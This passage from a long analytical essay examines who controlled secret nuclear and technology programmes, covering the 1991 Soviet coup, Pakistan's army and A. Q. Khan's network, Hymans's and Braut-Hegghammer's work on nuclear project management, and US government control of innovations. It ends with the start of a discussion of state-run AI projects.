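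On the morning of 19 August the plotters raised the alert level of the nuclear forces. A navigator told Sokov that at an air base near Khabarovsk, in the Far East, ground crews loaded nuclear weapons onto bombers for the first time he could remember. The airmen received sealed envelopes containing targets and arming codes. Northern Fleet submarines prepared to launch their missiles from port if ordered. The highest state of alert lasted only a few hours, and Sokov thinks its purpose was to warn the United States and its allies not to interfere.

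It is unclear whether the plotters could have started a nuclear war. Sokov says they could have ordered retaliation if the warning system had registered an attack, but does not know whether they could have fired without such a warning. Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan think it plausible that the plotters could have. They rely on a different account of the command system, in which the Soviet leader could order a first strike as long as the general staff turned his permission into a direct command.

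Accounts of the commanders' behaviour also conflict. The chiefs of the rocket forces, air force and navy did not support the coup, and Tertrais writes in the introduction that they agreed to cut the plotters off from the nuclear command system. Sokov believes the plotters could bypass them. The air force chief, Yevgeni Shaposhnikov, openly opposed the coup, yet the crews at Khabarovsk armed their aircraft. Both accounts could be partly true if the chiefs failed to stop the first alert but would later have refused an order to fire. Pauly and Sagan mistakenly name General Valentin Varennikov among the officers who resisted. He commanded the ground forces and was one of the plotters.

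Oleg Baklanov was the plotter most closely connected with building the weapons. He was the minister in charge of missiles and spacecraft from 1983 to 1988, then supervised the whole arms industry for the Communist Party. In 1991 he was Gorbachev's deputy on the Defence Council. He was also a member of the committee that claimed power and one of the men who went to Crimea to confront Gorbachev. He had good reason to want to save the Soviet Union, because the factory that built its heaviest missiles was in Ukraine. Two months after the coup, Russian experts proposed ending all missile development outside Russia.

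Baklanov is a rare example of someone who had run a strategic weapons programme and then tried to take over the state. But he joined the coup as a senior party official, and his factories gave him neither troops nor control of the missiles. The plotters needed Kryuchkov to isolate Gorbachev and Yazov to command the army. Baklanov's involvement is therefore better evidence that some managers strongly opposed the break-up of the country than that they had the power to prevent it.

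The coup collapsed on 21 August, after troops in Moscow did not attack the Russian parliament, where President Boris Yeltsin of the Russian republic was leading the resistance. Nuclear weapons were useless against a crowd in the capital. When the Soviet Union dissolved that December, Gorbachev handed his nuclear console to Yeltsin, who had already won the political struggle.

Shaposhnikov came closer to turning custody into political influence. After the dissolution he commanded the joint forces of the new states, and he and his chief of staff kept the other two consoles. In theory he answered to all the new presidents, but Sokov says this meant that in practice he answered to none. His staff drafted military agreements and began listing him as a signatory alongside the presidents. In the summer of 1992 he tried to become a voting member of their security council.

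He did not succeed for long. The new states were building their own armies, and in Ukraine many officers in the bomber and missile units had sworn allegiance to the Ukrainian government. In July 1993 Russia's defence minister, Pavel Grachev, took away Shaposhnikov's console.

### The always/never dilemma

Feaver's "always/never" dilemma is the tension between keeping weapons ready to fire on orders and keeping them safe from unauthorised use. It affects where a state keeps its weapons as well as how it locks them. A state can prepare to survive an enemy attack by spreading its weapons out, keeping them moving and giving commanders advance permission to fire, but the weapons are safer from rebels if they are stored together and the codes are withheld.

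China gave priority to ensuring that its nuclear weapons were never used by accident or without authorisation. Even after 22 Base joined the missile force, most warheads stayed in a central store, away from the missiles. But an enemy might destroy a concentrated stockpile in a first strike, and moving warheads by rail exposes them to theft or accident. In 1991 Chinese analysts complained that missile crews had too little training with live warheads.

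The Soviet launch system gave more weight to "always", because it let two military men act if the president disappeared. That made sense in a nuclear war, but in 1991 the defence minister was one of the plotters who isolated Gorbachev. Coded locks on the weapons do little to stop plotters who hold the codes. After the coup, Gorbachev and Yeltsin took the leaders' bodyguards and communications away from the KGB, but Sokov found no sign that anyone had changed the launch system.

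### Disagreements over the lessons

The two editors disagree about how much was at stake. Henry Sokolski writes in his preface that if rebels had seized the French device, the government would probably have fallen. Tertrais thinks the device was never really at risk, and that Thiry's refusal to test it would not have changed the outcome. Sokolski also doubts that the cases offer specific policies for today, because each government used the technology of its time and nobody can be sure what the main figures intended, especially when they have reasons to lie. Giles still draws ten lessons from the same material, one of which is that leaders should send explicit emergency orders to nuclear sites.

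Pauly and Sagan offer a more useful test for judging a near miss: how close it came to disaster, whether planning or luck prevented it, and whether the organisation changed its behaviour afterwards. By this test Algeria looks worrying, because so much depended on Thiry's personal loyalty. China's later behaviour looks better, if the turmoil really was the reason for its strict storage system. Feaver finds some support for optimism in each case, but thinks the improvised measures, confused commands and small mistakes mostly favour the pessimists.

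Tertrais has since become more reassuring. *“On the brink”—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents, and concluded that the people in charge had nearly always been careful. *The unbearable lightness of luck* takes the opposite side, treating France as an especially clear case of overconfidence in leaders' ability to control nuclear crises. The absence of a catastrophe can't settle this argument, because either care or luck could explain it.

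Jenkins believes the armies guarding nuclear weapons in China, the Soviet Union and Pakistan stayed united, and that a divided army would be much more dangerous. The warning seems right, but the Chinese and Soviet armies were less united than this suggests. In China, Wang reportedly threatened to seize a test site, and in 1991 Soviet commanders were on opposite sides of a coup.

Matthew Bunn thinks the book concentrates on the wrong moments, because the known thefts have been of nuclear material, not finished weapons, and did not happen during political crises. The International Atomic Energy Agency listed 18 confirmed cases of lost or stolen plutonium and highly enriched uranium between 1993 and 2007. Bunn blames complacency in ordinary times, when managers assume their existing security is good enough.

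Feaver sees control of nuclear weapons as the main symbol of political power in these crises. De Gaulle's test fits that description, but the weapons did not decide who won in any of the three countries. Feaver also suggests that foreign governments might make safe custody a condition for recognising anyone who claims power, which would give rivals a reason to protect the weapons. He concedes in a note that this policy would have required the United States to recognise the Soviet plotters in August 1991.

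## Pakistan: a nuclear programme outside elected governments' control

When Pakistan's army overthrew the prime minister in July 1977, it also took over a nuclear weapons programme that he had kept out of its hands. Elected governments have returned several times since, but none has fully recovered control. Feroz Hassan Khan traces the history in a chapter of the volume edited by Sokolski and Tertrais. He served in the army's nuclear secretariat from 1993, so he knows the system well and tends to defend it. (Khan is a very common surname in Pakistan, and several people in this history have it.)

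### Bhutto's programme and A. Q. Khan's laboratory

Zulfikar Ali Bhutto had wanted a bomb since the mid-1960s, when he was foreign minister, but the military ruler at the time feared losing Western aid. Bhutto came to power in 1971, after Pakistan lost a war with India and, with it, the eastern half of the country. On 20 January 1972 he gathered the country's scientists in Multan. He replaced the head of the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission with a friend, the reactor specialist Munir Ahmad Khan. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Bhutto turned a slow effort into a crash programme.

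A committee of ministers, officials and scientists removed obstacles to funding and purchasing. Bhutto deliberately left the generals out of its decisions. The army lent workers and buildings, and its senior officers knew the project's purpose, but they stayed out of its technical details and goals. Bhutto used secrecy to keep his own army at a distance, as Groves had done with politicians in the Manhattan Project.

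Abdul Qadeer (A. Q.) Khan, a metallurgist, had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He brought home designs for its centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 moves outwards and leaves slightly more uranium-235 near the middle. In the summer of 1976 Bhutto took the centrifuge work from the Commission and gave it to A. Q. Khan. Bhutto promised him open-ended funding and the direct access to the prime minister that only the Commission's chairman had previously had.

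Bhutto now had two routes to a bomb. The Commission was pursuing plutonium, but the centrifuges at Kahuta, near Islamabad, became the better prospect when France backed out of selling Pakistan a plutonium extraction plant. The Commission still made the uranium gas that Kahuta needed, and the two organisations later developed competing bomb designs and missiles. Rulers could compare the two, as Guston recommends, because each director had reason to point out the other's failures and neither could easily make himself indispensable. But the comparison could only show which laboratory was ahead. Munir Ahmad Khan had no authority over Kahuta and could not check what left its stores.

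### How the army took over

General Zia-ul-Haq seized power after protests over a disputed election. Bhutto, whom the new regime hanged in 1979, feared that Zia would trade the nuclear programme for conventional weapons or foreign aid, but Zia expanded it. He moved its coordination from the prime minister's office to his own chief of staff and ordered troops to defend Kahuta. As both president and army chief, he had sole control of the programme.

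Zia kept several of Bhutto's senior officials, including Ghulam Ishaq Khan, and took briefings from both leading scientists. He distrusted Munir Ahmad Khan as a protégé of Bhutto. According to Feroz Khan, Zia also suspected many of the Commission's staff of secretly belonging to the Ahmadi religious minority, and officials sidelined those under suspicion until investigators cleared them. As a result, the programme temporarily lost some of its specialists for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

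In August 1988 Zia died in a plane crash that also killed much of the military leadership. By then Pakistan had enough material to assemble a few devices at short notice. The new army chief, General Mirza Aslam Beg, could have declared martial law, but he followed the constitution, and Ghulam Ishaq Khan, as chairman of the Senate, became president. Ishaq Khan took charge of the nuclear programme because he knew more about it than anyone else in government.

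### What Benazir Bhutto and Nawaz Sharif could decide

Benazir Bhutto, Zulfikar's daughter, won the election that November. Before she took office, Beg told her that the army would support her if she backed Ghulam Ishaq Khan for president, kept the existing foreign minister, stayed out of the army's internal affairs and did not take revenge on Zia's family. She agreed, and then found that the president and the army chief had the decisive say on nuclear policy.

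She later said that they had withheld information about the programme from her. Beg told Feroz Khan that both laboratory heads had briefed her in full, and that she had agreed to limits on the programme in 1989. In June of that year she told the US Congress that Pakistan neither had nor intended to make a nuclear device. On the same visit the director of the CIA briefed her on her own country's programme. This gave her a second source to check her officials' reports against, but it also made the president and Beg stop trusting her and become reluctant to share secret details. So even on Feroz Khan's account, her complaint was justified for the last year of her government, which ended when the president dismissed her in August 1990.

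Her successor, Nawaz Sharif, quarrelled with the president, Ghulam Ishaq Khan, until the army chief, General Abdul Waheed, made both men resign in July 1993. The president did not trust the interim government, so he gave Waheed responsibility for the weapons programme and all its papers. A directorate at army headquarters coordinated the programme for the next five years. Feroz Khan concedes that the transfer removed the programme from elected representatives' oversight, but thinks events proved the president right.

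Sharif returned to power in 1997 and had parliament abolish the president's power to dissolve it, which made him much stronger than Benazir Bhutto had ever been. He decided to answer India's nuclear tests in May 1998 with Pakistan's own, and that October he forced the army chief to resign and appointed General Pervez Musharraf. He still seems not to have known everything his forces were doing. During fighting with India in 1999, President Bill Clinton asked him whether he knew that his army was preparing nuclear missiles. Bruce Riedel, the American official who took notes, wrote that Sharif seemed taken aback. Musharraf later denied any such preparations. When Sharif tried to dismiss him too, in October 1999, the army overthrew the government.

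### Did the bomb bring the army to power?

The dates suggest that the army's power in Pakistan did not come from its control of the bomb. Soldiers first took power in 1958, when the country had almost no nuclear research, and governed until 1971. The army gained control of the nuclear programme in 1977 because it had seized the state. Ghulam Ishaq Khan gave it the programme's papers in 1993 because he considered the army the country's most reliable institution. The troops who removed Sharif in 1999 did not need nuclear weapons to do so.

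The bomb may have helped the army keep its influence. Beg cited Ghulam Ishaq Khan's long nuclear experience as a reason to make him president. This comes close to political capture, because it used the programme to settle who held another office, but Beg could insist on his terms because he commanded the army. Secrecy also gave the generals an advantage in foreign policy, above all with the United States, because a prime minister who didn't know the state of the programme could hardly negotiate about it. Because nearly every party supported the bomb, a politician who challenged the people who controlled it risked looking disloyal. Benazir Bhutto and Sharif had each lost office once, and in their second terms both mostly left the arrangement alone.

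### What A. Q. Khan sold

A. Q. Khan could not buy equipment for Kahuta openly because other countries restricted the export of centrifuge parts. He therefore used middlemen and front companies, paid suppliers generously, and brought in cargo that Pakistani officials did not inspect. The same network could also send secret goods out of the country, and someone who saw a crate or a foreign payment could not easily tell whether it was for an import or an export.

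Few people were in a position to question A. Q. Khan. The army guarded his laboratory but had no legal authority over its scientists, who in the 1990s could appeal to the president, the prime minister or the army chief. Investigating Khan would also have been a considerable risk for any politician, because Zia had named the laboratory after him in 1981 and much of the public regarded him as the father of the bomb.

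In 1987 members of the network met Iranian officials in Dubai and sold them centrifuge drawings and sample parts. Iran bought more in the mid-1990s. Libya, which had far fewer specialists, ordered an entire enrichment plant and began receiving centrifuges in 1997. It also received a bomb design. According to Musharraf's memoirs, North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges. It had earlier sold Pakistan the missile that Kahuta produced under the name Ghauri.

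Feroz Khan attributes A. Q. Khan's "freelancing" to the divided authority of the 1990s, but the autonomy that Bhutto granted in 1976, and that every later ruler left in place, was probably a more basic cause. Divided authority explains part of the freelancing, but the Iranian deal began under Zia, who was both president and army chief, and the network was still supplying Libya after Musharraf had again combined the two offices.

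Musharraf grew suspicious of A. Q. Khan's dealings with North Korea and removed him from the laboratory in March 2001, but made him an adviser with ministerial rank to soften the dismissal. Khan's network carried on because much of its manufacturing was by then abroad. In October 2003 Western governments had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to an Italian port. Libya gave up its programme two months later and revealed where the equipment had come from.

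On 4 February 2004 A. Q. Khan confessed on Pakistani television, in English, and said that the government had not authorised his activities. Musharraf pardoned him the next day and kept him under house arrest, which a court ended in 2009. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him directly. He was never tried, so no court tested his confession.

### Did he act alone?

Pakistan's official position is that the state was negligent but not complicit. Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the Strategic Plans Division, the inquiry's parent body, said so on a visit to California in 2006. The inquiry led to the arrest of several military officials as well as scientists, and Pakistan sent centrifuge samples to the International Atomic Energy Agency over hardliners' objections. But the division was itself a military body, and some of the people who had the most to explain were former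 army chiefs.

Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, said that Beg had warned him in January 1990 that Pakistan might have to share nuclear technology with Iran if American support ended. Beg denied it. In 2008 A. Q. Khan withdrew his confession and said that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000, with Musharraf's knowledge. The government denied this. Khan's statement is weak evidence by itself, since he had a reputation to restore and one of his two accounts must be false.

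The case for official involvement is strongest for North Korea. The two governments were already trading in missiles, though Benazir Bhutto, who went to Pyongyang in 1993, always maintained that Pakistan had paid in cash. It is hard to believe that centrifuges left an army-guarded laboratory and were flown out without any officer noticing. The Libyan sales look much more like private business, because factories in several countries made the parts and the profits went to the network's members. For Iran, Rowen's recollection suggests that at least one army chief was willing, but not that he gave an order. A. Q. Khan certainly had help from people in the state, and Feroz Khan himself writes that politicians and civil and military officials took advantage of the trade. No public document proves that any government made the sales its policy.

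### The National Command Authority

Musharraf had proposed a new command structure to Sharif in April 1999. Sharif approved it in principle but asked his foreign minister to examine it, because he feared giving the armed forces a permanent say in security policy. Musharraf's government announced the structure in February 2000. A National Command Authority would decide on the use of nuclear weapons and direct their development. The Strategic Plans Division, set up in December 1998, would be its secretariat, and separate commands in the army, navy and air force would train the units.

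The Stimson Center reports that a 2007 ordinance gave the Authority ten members: the president, the prime minister, four ministers, and the heads of the three services and of their joint committee. When civilian rule returned, the president handed the chair to the prime minister, and parliament endorsed the system in 2010. Civilians therefore outnumbered officers, but their majority mattered less because the Authority was meant to decide by consensus. Tertrais writes in his introduction to the 2013 volume that few people doubted the military would have the final say on using nuclear weapons.

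The Strategic Plans Division ended the laboratories' independence. It brought the scientists under one command, introduced checks on staff and nuclear material, and built a security force of about 20,000. An amendment published by the National Assembly of Pakistan also routes the Authority's government money through the division. The government must still provide whatever funds are necessary, so the change gave the military, but not parliament, control over the scientists' budgets. Khan, the former officer, describes the division and its parent headquarters as the legal and actual authority on all nuclear matters, acting on the prime minister's behalf.

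### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 parliament passed the 27th Amendment to the constitution in less than a week (Abu Bakar Khan, *Pakistan dispatch*, 2025). It made the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, head of all the armed forces as Chief of Defence Forces. It also abolished the chairmanship of the joint chiefs, which, according to the newspaper Dawn, had given the navy and air force a place at the top of military decision-making for nearly fifty years.

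The amendment also created a Commander of the National Strategic Command to oversee the nuclear forces. The Express Tribune's *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank* (2026) reports that the prime minister fills the post on the army chief's recommendation, for three years at a time, and that nobody can challenge the appointment in court. General Aamer Raza became the first commander in July 2026. The EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, says he reports through the army's chain of command. It also says that removing Munir, the army chief, would take a two-thirds vote of parliament and that he has lifelong immunity from prosecution. A prime minister can be removed by a smaller vote. In 1998, Sharif removed an army chief by asking him to resign.

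On 20 August 2026 both houses passed two bills to bring ordinary law into line. The Express Tribune's *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026, amendments to National Command Authority Act 2010* (2026) reports that opposition members complained they had received no copies. Their leader asked for two or three days to read the bills, and they walked out before the vote. According to the state news agency APP, the government justified the change by saying that the three services had fought superbly together against India, although they had done so under the structure being replaced.

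Critics and defenders disagree about how much has changed. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) says that Munir will have full command of the Strategic Plans Division. The Wire, an Indian news site, says that he now has total authority over the weapons. A commentary in Asia Times replies that the prime minister still chairs the Authority and that centralised control will continue as before.

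The defenders are right on the formal point. The National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026) keeps the prime minister as chair. It gives the joint chairman's seat to the army chief, removes what was apparently the army chief's separate seat, and adds the new nuclear commander. The number of officers therefore seems to stay at four, but one of them is now appointed on another's recommendation.

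The other new law may matter more. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026* (2026) gives the Chief of Defence Forces operational command of the armed forces, makes him the prime minister's principal military adviser, and overrides any law that conflicts with it. It does not mention the National Command Authority. If the prime minister and the army chief disagreed about the nuclear forces, each could cite a statute, and the army chief would have custody of the weapons.

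## Comparing the programmes: what control cost and who gained power

Pakistan's army has kept control of the country's nuclear programme through several changes of government. Most of the people who ran the other programmes eventually lost control of them, or kept it only as long as a ruler allowed.

| Programme | Who directed the work | Who controlled the money | How the state enforced secrecy | Who had authority over use | Who gained or lost political power |
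|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | General Groves, under a small policy committee | Roosevelt, then the Army; seven members of Congress knew the purpose | Compartmentalisation, clearances and Groves's own intelligence service | Groves and the Secretary of War in practice; Truman from 10 August 1945 | Scientists gained little say over use; the Army lost the programme in 1947 |
| US nuclear weapons after 1946 | A civilian commission | Congress | Restricted Data and FBI checks | The president | Oppenheimer lost his influence; the armed forces regained custody |
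| Soviet atomic project | Beria's Special Committee | The committee set its own needs | Closed towns, police and fear of punishment | Stalin | Beria's colleagues had him shot; physicists protected their own field |
| German rockets | Army Ordnance, then an SS general | The Army, later sharing production with Speer's ministry | An isolated site and the Gestapo | Hitler; the SS general commanded the launching units | The SS gained the programme; the engineers gained no say in the state |
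| Apollo | NASA's civilian administrator | Congress, every year | Mostly open; a separate agency hid the spy satellites | The president and Congress set the goal | NASA lost much of its budget before the first landing |
| US cryptography | The NSA inside government; academics and companies outside | The NSA, civilian research funds and private firms | Secrecy orders, export licences and voluntary review | Anyone who had a published method | The NSA lost its hold on the subject |
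| China's bomb | Zhou Enlai and Marshal Nie Rongzhen | The central government | Remote sites, later under direct army control | Mao | Scientists needed Zhou and Nie to protect them |
| Pakistan's bomb | Bhutto, then the army | The state, now through a military-run division | Secrecy that also kept out prime ministers | A body chaired by the prime minister; the army has custody | The army kept the power it already had; A. Q. Khan lost his laboratory |

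The French generals' revolt of 1961 and the Moscow coup of 1991 don't fit these columns, because they were struggles over states that already had nuclear devices.

A programme could be large without being secret, as Apollo was. Secrecy mainly affected who could refuse funding. Congress could cut NASA's budget, but almost nobody there could question the Manhattan Project's.

### Hymans's count of nuclear projects

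It is harder to say whether tight control sped up or slowed a programme, because no one can observe how the Soviet project would have gone under a milder ruler. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans tries to find out by comparing seventeen states that firmly decided to build a nuclear explosive. He measures the time from that decision to the first successful test, or to working weapons if the state did not test.

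All seven nuclear weapons projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began between 1970 and 2010, only those of South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea succeeded, taking about seventeen years on average. Hymans left the outcome of Iran's project undecided. Iran still had no bomb in June 2025, forty years after the start date he gives, when the United States attacked three of its nuclear sites, according to StratNews Global's *Why Every Smart Dictator Wants To Go Nuclear*.

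If technical knowledge were the main obstacle, one would expect the opposite, since later projects could learn from earlier ones. Hymans blames bad management. He thinks scientists and engineers work well on a bomb if they have ample resources, control their own methods and care about the result, usually out of national pride. Rulers who override their professional judgement slow them down. Such interference is most likely in what he calls neo-patrimonial states, where one leader's wishes count for more than rules and offices. In "legal-rational" states, officials have enough independence to keep politicians out of technical decisions.

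Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, also considers other explanations, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. He points out that the treaty's inspections were weak until the early 1990s, and that inspectors missed a huge Iraqi project until the end of the 1991 Gulf War. He also rejects poverty as an explanation, because the states that failed were richer when they started, with an average income of $5,520 per head against $3,773 for the states that succeeded. But income per head is a poor measure of industrial strength, because an oil state like Libya can have plenty of money and very few engineers.

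China is Hymans's main example of good management in an unlikely place. Nie Rongzhen put technical skill ahead of political reliability and described himself as a servant of the experts. China tested its bomb in 1964, three years before its target date. If the work had only kept to schedule, the Cultural Revolution would have begun before the test, and Hymans doubts that China would have had a bomb even ten years later. The Carnegie Endowment's review of the book (2013) concludes that a project does best with high priority, a gifted manager and political leaders who do not interfere.

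The averages come from only seventeen cases and depend heavily on single countries. South Africa took 5 years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29, so without North Korea the later average would be under 12. Hymans himself calls all lists of nuclear projects "quite unreliable", partly because states still hide what they did.

Hymans's count may also make the early period look too successful. It leaves out Nazi Germany, Sweden and Switzerland because they never fully committed themselves to a bomb. But a project that failed early can easily look like one that nobody took seriously. The dataset Hymans started from classified Yugoslavia as merely exploring the idea, apparently because its project came to nothing. He reclassified it because President Tito had directly ordered a bomb in 1974. A similar review of the earlier cases might turn up more failures.

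### Iraq and Libya

Iraq spent about a billion dollars on its nuclear weapons project in the 1980s and produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium. Hymans thinks Saddam Hussein's regime gradually destroyed the scientists' morale by distrusting them, dividing them and ordering them about. By contrast, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo who used archives and interviews to study the Iraqi and Libyan programmes, writes in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016) that scientists ran both programmes without interference most of the time, and that neither ruler knew how his programme was doing.

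In 1985 Saddam's leading scientists promised him a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody was willing to tell him. When they could no longer deny the delays, they blamed another agency, headed by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil. Saddam responded by putting Kamil in charge of the bomb programme.

Libya's programme was in a worse state. Some staff stayed away because of the commute or second jobs, according to Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), also by Braut-Hegghammer. Technicians left equipment in its packaging because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would break it, and sand clogged the research reactor's pipes. Muammar Gaddafi's government could not simply dismiss people, because the country had so few scientists.

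Braut-Hegghammer attributes these failures to how the two men held power. Each weakened the state's institutions so that they could not threaten him, which left those institutions unable to plan a complicated project or check its progress. Saddam realised that his scientists were keeping things from him but had no way to audit them. At a 2017 seminar reported by VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, she also gave a simpler explanation, that the programmes failed mainly because neither leader made the bomb his top priority.

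Gaurav Kampani, one of three reviewers of Hymans's book in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), reaches a similar view from Hymans's own evidence. Saddam mostly left the scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, but they achieved little. Kampani puts much of the blame on Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who led the work. Jafar insisted on his own version of the electromagnetic method instead of the proven American one, and he compartmentalised information so strictly that colleagues could hardly consult one another. Kampani adds that the institutions a state would normally use to check what experts tell it have no access to a secret programme, so secrecy worsens the principal-agent problem for the ruler who imposes it.

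The Iraqi scientists were not free in other respects. The New York Review of Books says that the regime arrested and tortured Hussein Shahristani, one of the programme's leaders, for supposed political deviation, and put Jafar under house arrest after he tried to defend Shahristani. Hymans writes that during the Gulf War the regime made top nuclear workers stay inside their facilities as human shields. Terrifying his scientists did not help Saddam tell whether their machines worked.

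Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer disagree most about the years after 1987. Hymans thinks political control became suffocating under Kamil. Braut-Hegghammer thinks the programme was then beginning to make progress, and notes that Kamil ignored Saddam's ban on foreign help and bought equipment from Germany. In her view, Iraq would probably have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. Hymans thinks no breakthrough was near, and that even the International Atomic Energy Agency's estimate of 1994 at the earliest was too generous. Scholars still disagree this much about Iraq even though inspectors spent years examining its programme, so their conclusions about countries with closed archives deserve a good deal of caution.

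### The Soviet exception

The Soviet Union is a difficult case for Hymans. Stalin was at least as arbitrary as the other rulers in the count, and Beria ran the project, yet it was the second fastest, taking only four years. Matthew Fuhrmann, another reviewer in the roundtable, accepts that scientists need autonomy but doubts that it comes from a state's institutions, because Soviet and Chinese scientists apparently had it without such institutions. The United States is a difficult case too, because it built the bomb fastest but scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of government quality that Hymans uses.

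Hymans replies that "institutions are not destiny", because an exceptional manager such as Nie can prevent the interference that weak institutions make likely. He concedes that the index is very crude. Relying on the historian David Holloway, he argues that Soviet scientists controlled their own work much as American, British and French scientists did. The Blackwell's synopsis of Holloway's book similarly describes Soviet physics as an island of intellectual autonomy that the bomb project had saved.

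This reply is only partly convincing. Kurchatov could pursue several routes to the bomb at once, and his colleagues tested the stolen American design with their own calculations. But the design may have saved them years, however the programme was managed. And if Hymans can attribute every exception to an unusual manager, it is hard to see what evidence would count against his theory.

Coercion also probably worked better for manual work than for science, because a guard can see whether prisoners have dug a tunnel but not whether a physicist's calculation is right. The Soviet police could therefore use forced labour in mines and on building sites without knowing any physics. Beria checked the scientists by comparing competing groups and using stolen American documents. Saddam had competing agencies too, but Braut-Hegghammer writes that they blamed one another for problems, which made it harder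 for him to oversee the work.

### How often the US government has controlled major innovations

Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer study only nuclear weapons, so we can't infer from their work how often governments control important technologies in general. There is one rough estimate for the United States, made to help forecast whether the government would control the first artificial general intelligence. It uses researcher Bill Anderson-Samways's list of 27.5 innovations from 1886 to 2023, including the computer and the first synthetic virus.

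The estimate counts an innovation as government-controlled if the US government could take at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying it. Regulation alone is not enough, but a joint project with a company can qualify. Some innovations had several developers working under different arrangements, so the government gets a fraction of the credit. The fractions and whole cases add up to 7.7, and

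$$\frac{7.7}{27.5} = 0.28,$$

or 28 per cent.

The government controlled 35 per cent of innovations during the world wars and the Cold War (5.37 of 15.5) and 19 per cent at other times (2.33 of 12). It also controlled 38 per cent (3 of 8) of the innovations that would cost over a billion dollars today, after allowing for the growth of the economy, compared with 24 per cent of the cheaper ones.

One critic objected that the estimate codes "government control" too loosely. It gives the government no credit for the aeroplane, because the Wright brothers invented it privately, even though manufacturers built huge numbers of aircraft for the government during the Second World War. It also gives none for decoding the human genome, which the government started, directed and largely paid for. The estimate's author replied that the labels were imperfect but reasonable on average.

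The treatment of the aeroplane can be defended, since it depends on whether one counts invention or mass production. The treatment of the genome is harder to defend, and with so few cases it affects the results. Giving the government full credit for the genome would raise the overall rate to about 32 per cent and the peacetime rate from 19 to 28 per cent, which would remove more than half of the difference between war and peace.

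The list has other problems. It includes both "nanotechnology", a whole field, and a single technique for changing which hosts a virus can infect, but omits the gene-editing method CRISPR. The estimate also treats people on the Manhattan Project as government employees, although most worked for contractors. The 28 per cent figure is therefore useful mainly as a sign that government control of major innovations has been neither rare nor normal in the United States.

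### Why scientists rarely captured power

None of these studies was designed to explain why scientists so rarely gained power over the rest of the state. Several explanations are plausible, and the cases fit some better than others.

Scientists depended on the state for money and materials, but this does not seem to be the main reason they gained little power, because less dependent researchers also gained little power over the state. American cryptographers needed no scarce materials and often had other sources of money. They defeated many of the controls on their own work but gained no power over other government decisions. A. Q. Khan had suppliers abroad and became unusually independent, yet Musharraf still removed him from his laboratory.

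Divided expertise explains the position of ordinary staff better than that of directors. Compartmentalisation kept most workers from understanding the whole programme, but Groves and Kurchatov understood it well. Even so, political leaders could usually find another expert. Stalin could rely on Kurchatov when Kapitsa complained, and Pakistan's leaders had two rival laboratories.

Argentina's president, Juan Perón, did much worse by relying on one man. In 1948 he chose Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist with no peer-reviewed publications, to produce controlled nuclear fusion in a secret island laboratory. Perón announced Richter's success to the world, but it soon emerged that Richter had misread his own experiment. The head of the Argentine Physics Association said he would now serve the president only as a member of Richter's firing squad. In Hymans's account, Richter gained a laboratory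 by fooling Perón but no share in the government.

Loyalty probably mattered a great deal, since many scientists wanted their country to have the weapon. Its effect is hard to test because a scientist who obeys out of conviction behaves much like one who obeys out of fear. Unhappy scientists often left or bargained over their own conditions. Thousands of Yugoslav scientists and other specialists moved to the West, and by the time Tito ordered a bomb in 1974, he no longer had the people to build it. In 1977, during a conflict between Egypt and Libya, Egyptians working in Libya's programme effectively went on strike and apparently won better terms. Both groups had leverage, but there is no sign that either used it to seek political power.

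Laboratory directors' lack of armed force better explains why they had far less political power than Beria and Pakistan's generals, who had police or soldiers before they had a nuclear programme. Directors could delay a bomb, but they had no power to arrest ministers. Running a bomb programme was no substitute for armed force, and it did not protect Beria from arrest.

Rivals within the regime also help explain why powerful managers fell. Beria's colleagues united against him, and the SS took the German rocket programme from the army. Pakistan also fits this explanation, because no other institution there has been strong enough to take the bomb back from the army. But the army has few rivals largely because it has most of the soldiers, so it is unclear from this case whether armed force or the absence of rivals matters more.

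The cases are too few to separate these explanations, and very few scientists tried to gain political power. Kapitsa asked for a veto over administrators and Szilard for an advisory group, and both were refused. Capture was rare, but this is weak evidence that a determined attempt would have failed.

Quieter kinds of influence may have been more common. Hymans argues that in France, India and Israel, officials kept nuclear projects moving while political leaders had doubts. In December 1954, Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France decided to build a bomb. Several of his successors tried to ignore the decision, but France tested a bomb in February 1960. The officials seem to have had considerable influence over a major national decision, but this falls short of political capture because the decision concerned their own programme.

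Historians would need minutes and private papers to find more cases like this, but nuclear states seldom release them. Much of what outsiders know about Pakistan's programme, for example, comes from a former officer in the army's nuclear secretariat. If a programme's managers or guardians captured a state, they could decide which of its records to release.

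## How the precedents are used in the debate over AI

In the debate over AI, people cite the Manhattan Project both as a model and as a mistake to avoid. They usually rely on one or two facts about it, and the rest of the record often gives their arguments less support.

### Proposals for a state programme

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for state control in "The Project", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to take charge of the most advanced AI research by 2027 or 2028. He thought a start-up could not keep its work from Chinese spies, and that such a powerful technology belonged under the government's chain of command, not a chief executive's. He imagined the government working with the companies much as it does with defence contractors, rather than simply seizing them, and the leading researchers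 moving to secure sites.

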